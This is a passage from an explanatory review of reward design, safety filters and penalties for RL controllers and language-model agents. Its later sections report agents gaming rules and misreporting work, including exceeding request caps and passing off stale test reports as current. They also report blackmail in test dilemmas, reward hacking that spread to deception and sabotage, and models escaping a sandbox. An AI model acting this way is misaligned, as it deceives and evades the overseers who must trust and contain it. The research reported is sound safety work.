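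Weights also allow a policy to neglect one goal in exchange for another. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, tried to prevent this in a controller for EAST, a tokamak, which is a fusion machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They trained and tested it in simulation. The reward covers:

- the plasma's current and density
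- the position of its centre, the shape of its boundary and the magnetic flux there
- the height at which it touches the inner wall
- the positions of two points where the magnetic field lines at its edge cross, and the balance between them
- the spread of currents among the main coils, the current in a stabilising coil, and how close each shaping coil is to its maximum

Most of these errors d become scores between 0 and 1 through the formula

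r = 1/(1 + (d/m)²)

where m is the error that earns half marks. For the plasma current, m is 50 kiloamperes, so an error of 50 scores 0.5 and an error of about 17 scores 0.9. The researchers then average the scores with weights proportional to exp(−5r), which gives most of the weight to the worst one. If one goal scores 1 and another 0.5, the combined reward is 0.54, whereas a plain average would be 0.75. Improving the weaker goal is then almost the only way to earn more. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) combines three shape errors in a similar way for another tokamak.

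The EAST controller also shows how a reward can complement a hard limit. The system keeps every shaping coil within its rated 12.5 kiloamperes, whatever the policy outputs. The reward discourages the controller from operating right next to that limit by staying at its full value up to 95 per cent of a coil's maximum and falling to 0.05 at 100 per cent.

### When learning needs a push

The EAST controller could also score well for keeping the plasma steady without ever trying to move it off the inner wall. A discharge starts with a small plasma resting against that wall. The controller has to move it into a "diverted" state, in which magnetic fields hold it off the wall, but can only do this after a few hundred steps of good control.

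Adishchev and colleagues therefore add 1 to the reward at every step once the plasma is in the diverted phase. The rest of the reward lies between 0 and 1, so any diverted plasma scores at least as high as a plasma against the wall that meets its targets perfectly. The trained controller reached the diverted state in 86 per cent of 1,024 test scenarios and held it to the end in 58 per cent. But it stretched the plasma much faster than its targets specified, because the bonus outweighed the penalty for temporary shape errors. The researchers think the extra stretching may also make the transition smoother. Rewarding the diverted state permanently made sense here because reaching it was itself a goal. A designer who only wants to guide learning needs a reward term that does not change the goal.

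Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found such a term. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. Each move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A robot is in a corridor with three cells, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and a goal beyond cell 2. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the run, no other step earns anything, and γ is 0.9. The cells have potentials 1, 2 and 3, and the goal has potential 0. With shaping, stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, while stepping back earns −1.1. The robot gets useful feedback from its first move, long before it reaches the goal. The table compares the direct route with one that includes a detour.

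| Route | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total of extras | Original return | New return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, goal | 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, goal | 0.8, −1.1, 0.8, 0.7, −3 | −1 | 6.56 | 5.56 |

Both returns fall by exactly 1, so the direct route keeps its lead. The reason is that each potential along the way enters the sum twice, once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, with the same discount. After T steps, all that remains is

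γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If every final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(first state), whichever route the robot takes. In a task that never ends, the first term goes to zero as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that the result holds for any system dynamics.

A simple bonus for progress doesn't have this property. Suppose the robot earns 4 for each step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back. The direct route then has a return of 18.9, but moving back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever has a return of 21.1. Ng and colleagues trace several known failures of reward shaping to extra rewards that lack the potential form. They also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environments. The exceptions are multiplying all rewards by the same positive number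 and adding a constant to them.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that for algorithms that keep a table of estimated returns for each state and action, adding the shaping term has the same effect on learning as starting those estimates at the potentials instead of zero. The potential is therefore an initial guess that experience can correct. A bad guess may slow learning but doesn't change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, cautions that this equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks, and that much less is known in theory about when shaping makes a task easier to learn.

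Potentials are safe to add because they don't change the optimal policy, but they can't replace a safety penalty for the same reason, since the penalty works by changing that policy. For the cart twenty steps from the wall, driving at full speed into the wall earned 2 more units than stopping. A potential changes both returns by the same amount, so crashing remains the better choice, while a penalty above 16.5 reverses the order. In the formula, the penalty acts like a potential of −P on the crashed state, instead of zero. The final term then no longer cancels, and it lowers the return only of policies that crash.

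The designer can also combine the two, using the penalty to determine which policy is best and the potential to give the warning earlier. Suppose the penalty for a crash is 17, and infeasible states have a potential of −17 while all other states, including the crashed one, have zero. The cart then loses 15.3 as soon as it enters an infeasible state, and later extra rewards offset this loss, so the total is the same as with the penalty alone. The designer still needs the stopping-distance formula, as with a penalty applied as soon as a crash becomes unavoidable.

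### Soft terms in training and a hard filter in use

A common design puts the task and the graded preferences in the reward and uses a filter to enforce the hard limits when the controller is in use. For FAITH's humanoid, for example, the reward covers foot slip and contact forces, and the filter covers the protected areas.

The most practical objection is that adding a filter only after training can reduce both performance and safety. When Zhang and colleagues trained the robot car's policy without letting it adapt to the filter, its return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and its safety rate from 100 to 98.4 per cent. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in use. In its experiments, two simulated four-legged robots each tried to reach the other's end of a field, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused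 a collision. Policies trained with a filter had a higher win rate than those trained with eight other safe-training methods. The researchers also prove that perfect filters leave neither player open to exploitation, provided the opponent also commits to safe actions.

Training with the filter isn't always possible, for instance when an engineer receives a finished policy. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on finished robot policies in eight combinations of policy and benchmark. Safety improved in all eight, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. But even with an exact simulator of the robot's surroundings, the filter raised safety in one combination from 40.4 to only 63.4 per cent.

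How a filter corrects an action also matters, because the closest safe action may take the robot into situations its policy never encountered in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) describes a filter that keeps the robot on its planned path and only slows it down. In simulation, the task success rate was 51 per cent higher with this filter than with a barrier-function filter. On real robots, the policies succeeded about 80 per cent of the time with or without the path-keeping filter.

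Researchers also disagree about whether the reward should contain safety terms when a filter already enforces the limit. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter makes such terms unnecessary, and Wu and colleagues train their policies without them. The terms are more useful if the controller may have to run without its filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains policies with a filter and an extra term that teaches them to reproduce the filter's corrections, then removes the filter. For one of the two types of simulated vehicle, only the two variants trained without this term collided in the training scenes.

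Safety terms can also protect against errors in the filter. Training a policy for maximum return behind a filter does not discourage it from approaching the edge of the safe set, and in the cart test FAITH drove along that edge. At position 0.5, the highest safe speed is 1. A cart passing at that speed hits the wall if its brakes are even slightly weaker than assumed in the filter. A small penalty for a low stopping margin might reduce the speed to 0.9, and the cart could then stop with as little as 81 per cent of the assumed braking power. The designer still has to decide how much speed to give up for the extra margin.

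## The same dispute over language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act, for example by running programs, sending messages or placing orders. After teaching the model to predict text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the work it has completed by the end of a task. The agent is then a learned controller, and its designer can penalise violations in the reward or build the software to block them.

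A filter is harder to build for an agent than for the cart. The cart could only choose an acceleration between −1 and 1, while an agent can write its own programs and gains more options whenever someone connects a new tool. The cart's stopping distance had a formula, but no equation predicts what will follow from an email to a customer. Whether an action is a violation can also depend on earlier events. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) describes a user who withdraws permission to use an external service and later restores it for public data only. An agent that then resumes its old work may send restricted data to the service, even though it completes the task correctly.

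### Limits that software can check

Some limits on agents are still exact. Suppose an agent may spend 1,000 dollars and has already spent 940. A filter that adds the price of each proposed order to the total will accept an order for 50 dollars and block one for 80. This filter is simpler than the cart's, which had to allow for braking distance, because spending stops as soon as the filter blocks an order. Checking one order at a time therefore keeps the total within the cap, provided that the filter sees every order and knows its price. Software can similarly check whether an agent has permission to read a file or contact a server.

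Besanson builds the SARC framework around such checks. The name stands for state, action space, reward and constraints, and the framework keeps hard rules out of the reward, in code that runs whenever the agent acts. For each rule, the designer specifies its source, its type, the condition to test, how to test it and the response to a violation. The software then applies the rules through four components:

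- A gate checks each action before it starts and blocks any that would break a hard rule.
- A monitor follows an action in progress, for instance by adding up its costs, and can interrupt it.
- An auditor compares the situation before and after an action. It can't prevent that action, but it can prevent the next one.
- A router sends doubtful cases to a person. If nobody decides in time, the system blocks the action.

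A rule's strength also depends on where it is placed. Besanson considers an instruction in the prompt the weakest option and calls a legal requirement that exists only there "an aspiration". Code in the program that runs the agent is stronger, but the agent may find a way around it. A limit inside the tool is stronger still, and Besanson ranks controls outside the agent's process, such as network rules, as the strongest.

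Besanson's rare-violation counterexample only weakly supports this design. A better argument for it is that an outside auditor can confirm from the system's records which rules it applied, without access to the model.

In a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds, SARC allowed no hard violations when its checks were exact. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks and their enforcement, the remaining violations depended on the error rate, not on how often the agent had a chance to break a rule. Both results follow almost directly from the design, and neither measures how often a designer can write exact checks for real work.

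A spending cap takes one line of code, but a rule against misleading customers has no comparable formula. A designer could ask another language model to judge each message, but Besanson advises against such checks because they are slow and as unpredictable as the agent they are supposed to control. Besanson also says that SARC is not a safety guarantee, since, like Malik's grid filter, it permits whatever its conditions leave out.

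### Training with a penalty for violations

Shen tested whether a penalty could teach an agent to respect such limits without a filter. The agent was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with about four billion parameters. In the main task, it had to complete computing jobs, either locally or by sending requests to an external service. The instructions capped the number of requests, but the service accepted requests beyond the cap, and work from those extra requests still earned reward. Shen verified that the agent could complete each training task within the rules, and that at least one way of breaking them would earn more than any compliant solution.

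One copy of the model learned from the task reward alone. Another received the same reward minus a penalty λ if it had broken a rule at any point in the attempt. If V_c is the highest reward available without a violation and V_v the highest with one, the best policy complies when

λ > V_v − V_c

Delay and rarity don't increase the penalty needed here, because exceeding the cap is always a violation and the penalty isn't discounted. In a related task, the best compliant attempt earned 0.87 and a known violating one earned 0.91, so any penalty above 0.04 would make that violation the worse choice, and Shen set the penalty, λ, to 1.

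The table shows results on 24 test tasks, each attempted twice under each level of permission. Useful work has a maximum of 1. A profitable violation is one that earned more than any compliant attempt could.

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted permission: completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted permission: profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
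| Restricted permission: useful work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Expanded permission: useful work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent more productive but much less compliant. With the penalty, it complied more often and did slightly more work than before training. It used the extra requests in 93.8 per cent of attempts when the instructions allowed them, so it had not simply learned to avoid the external service. All three versions reached the minimum goal in every attempt under restricted permission.

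In one run, the agent learned to violate the cap even though only a quarter of its training tasks rewarded violations. After 128 training updates, it committed a profitable violation in 97.9 per cent of restricted attempts.

In a software-repair task, the agent could raise its score by presenting out-of-date test reports as current. After training on the task reward alone, it broke the rules in all 48 restricted attempts and scored 0.07 out of 1 for actual repairs. With the penalty, it broke no rules and scored 0.81, so the penalty also improved its repairs.

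In the main task, four of the 48 restricted attempts still exceeded the cap after training with the penalty. None of the four was shown to earn more than the best compliant attempt, so they were probably mistakes, and a larger penalty might not have prevented them. A counter in the external service could have blocked every excess request. Shen left those requests possible to study what the agent learned, and did not compare the penalty with a filter.

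Adding the penalty later was less effective. Shen took an agent that had already learned to break the rules and continued its training, either on the task reward alone or with the penalty added. The agent exceeded the cap in 44 of 48 attempts without the penalty and in 34 of 48 with it. This may be partly because the training algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt breaks the rules, the penalty lowers all the scores equally and has no effect. With eight independent attempts per group and a violation rate of 90 per cent, every attempt would break the rules in about 43 per cent of groups.

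### How far the restraint carried over

To apply this penalty, the designer needs software that recognises violations, which is also most of what a filter needs. If the same software can run while the agent is in use, a filter enforces the rule more reliably than the penalty does. The penalty is more valuable if the agent's learned restraint carries over to tasks for which nobody has written a check.

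Shen tested this on several new kinds of task. In the release tasks, the agent had to publish a result with a valid test report and approval. The owner changed the requirements partway through, so the agent had to renew both. The table gives the share of restricted-permission attempts in which the agent broke no rules.

| New task | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
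| Separate request cap for each account | 65.6% | 18.8% | 84.4% |
| Release with changing requirements | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, with changing permissions as well | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Changing requirements, described as warehouse work | 77.1% | 52.1% | 87.5% |
| Changing requirements, described as public services | 27.1% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| Dividing resources, after training only on software repair | 37.1% | 25.8% | 37.1% |

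In every row, the penalty-trained agent complied more often than the agent trained on the task reward alone. Its advantage over the model before training was less consistent. In the resource-division task, the penalty prevented the harm done by task-only training but left violations as common as before training.

The warehouse and public-services tasks used the same computations and rules but different descriptions and tool names. Compliance was 87.5 per cent in one and 45.8 per cent in the other. A filter built on Shen's checking code would have worked equally well in both, because the code tests the system's state rather than the task's description.

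These results come from one small model, and each comparison uses a single trained copy, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. The instructions also stated the relevant rules in every task, and an agent may have more trouble following unstated rules.

### Narrower learning in Claude

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has found that good behaviour learned in one setting doesn't always appear in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. It misbehaved in 22 per cent of tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

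Examples in which the AI also gave ethical reasons for its choice worked better, cutting the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn that such training can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

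A model trained on conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma improved just as much on the test, with one twenty-eighth as much text. It also did best in the audits. This suggests that a model can learn principles that apply beyond its training examples, but that examples of correct behaviour alone may not teach them.

Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples, so they are only indirect evidence about penalties, although Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects with reinforcement learning. The audits also covered a much wider range of behaviour than Shen's tests, in which the agent had to follow rules stated in its instructions. Both studies are consistent with a penalty teaching an agent to follow stated rules more carefully without improving its judgment elsewhere.

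Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks reward cheating. Anthropic had examined that situation in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotaged code for the safety study. Further training with human feedback made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

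Training instructions that strictly warned against cheating led to far more misbehaviour than instructions that permitted it. The proposed explanation is that a model with permission to cheat doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage. Forbidding something in the prompt while rewarding it may therefore teach the model other misbehaviour as well. Shen's task-only training had this conflict, but Shen did not test whether it led to other misbehaviour.

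Whether cheating spreads to other misbehaviour may depend on how the model was trained. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat in some situations and sometimes found new ways to cheat, but it did not become more broadly misaligned.

### Removing the opportunity

Reward hacking is still common in some current models. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that includes a test for it. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a rate of 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested. The rate was 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10 per cent for models from several other developers. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9 per cent for Grok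 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates show that low levels of cheating are achievable, but not which training methods achieved them. Even 0.8 per cent may be too high for an agent that works all day. If it had 100 independent opportunities to cheat and took each with that probability, it would have about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once.

Designers can also remove opportunities to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on computer tasks that contained shortcuts, such as a file of answers within the agent's reach. Simple changes to the environment, including tighter file access, lowered the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 88 per cent, without reducing task success. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, but an agent can't use an answer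 file it can't reach, however hard the task is.

A boundary can also fail against a capable optimiser. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The cart's policy can't get around its filter because it can only output an acceleration. An agent that writes and runs programs may be able to affect the computer that enforces its limits, or find a route that the filter doesn't cover. SARC requires every action to pass through a check, and Besanson expects engineers to verify this by inspecting the system's routes, but they can inspect only the routes they know about. A penalty for attempts to bypass the checks could give the agent less reason to look for other routes, but it would apply only to attempts that the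 designer detects. Shen's results suggest introducing the penalty early, before the agent has learned that breaking the rules earns more reward. The agent would still need the checks during use, because policies trained behind a filter can come to depend on it, and even Shen's penalty-trained agent sometimes exceeded a cap stated in its instructions.
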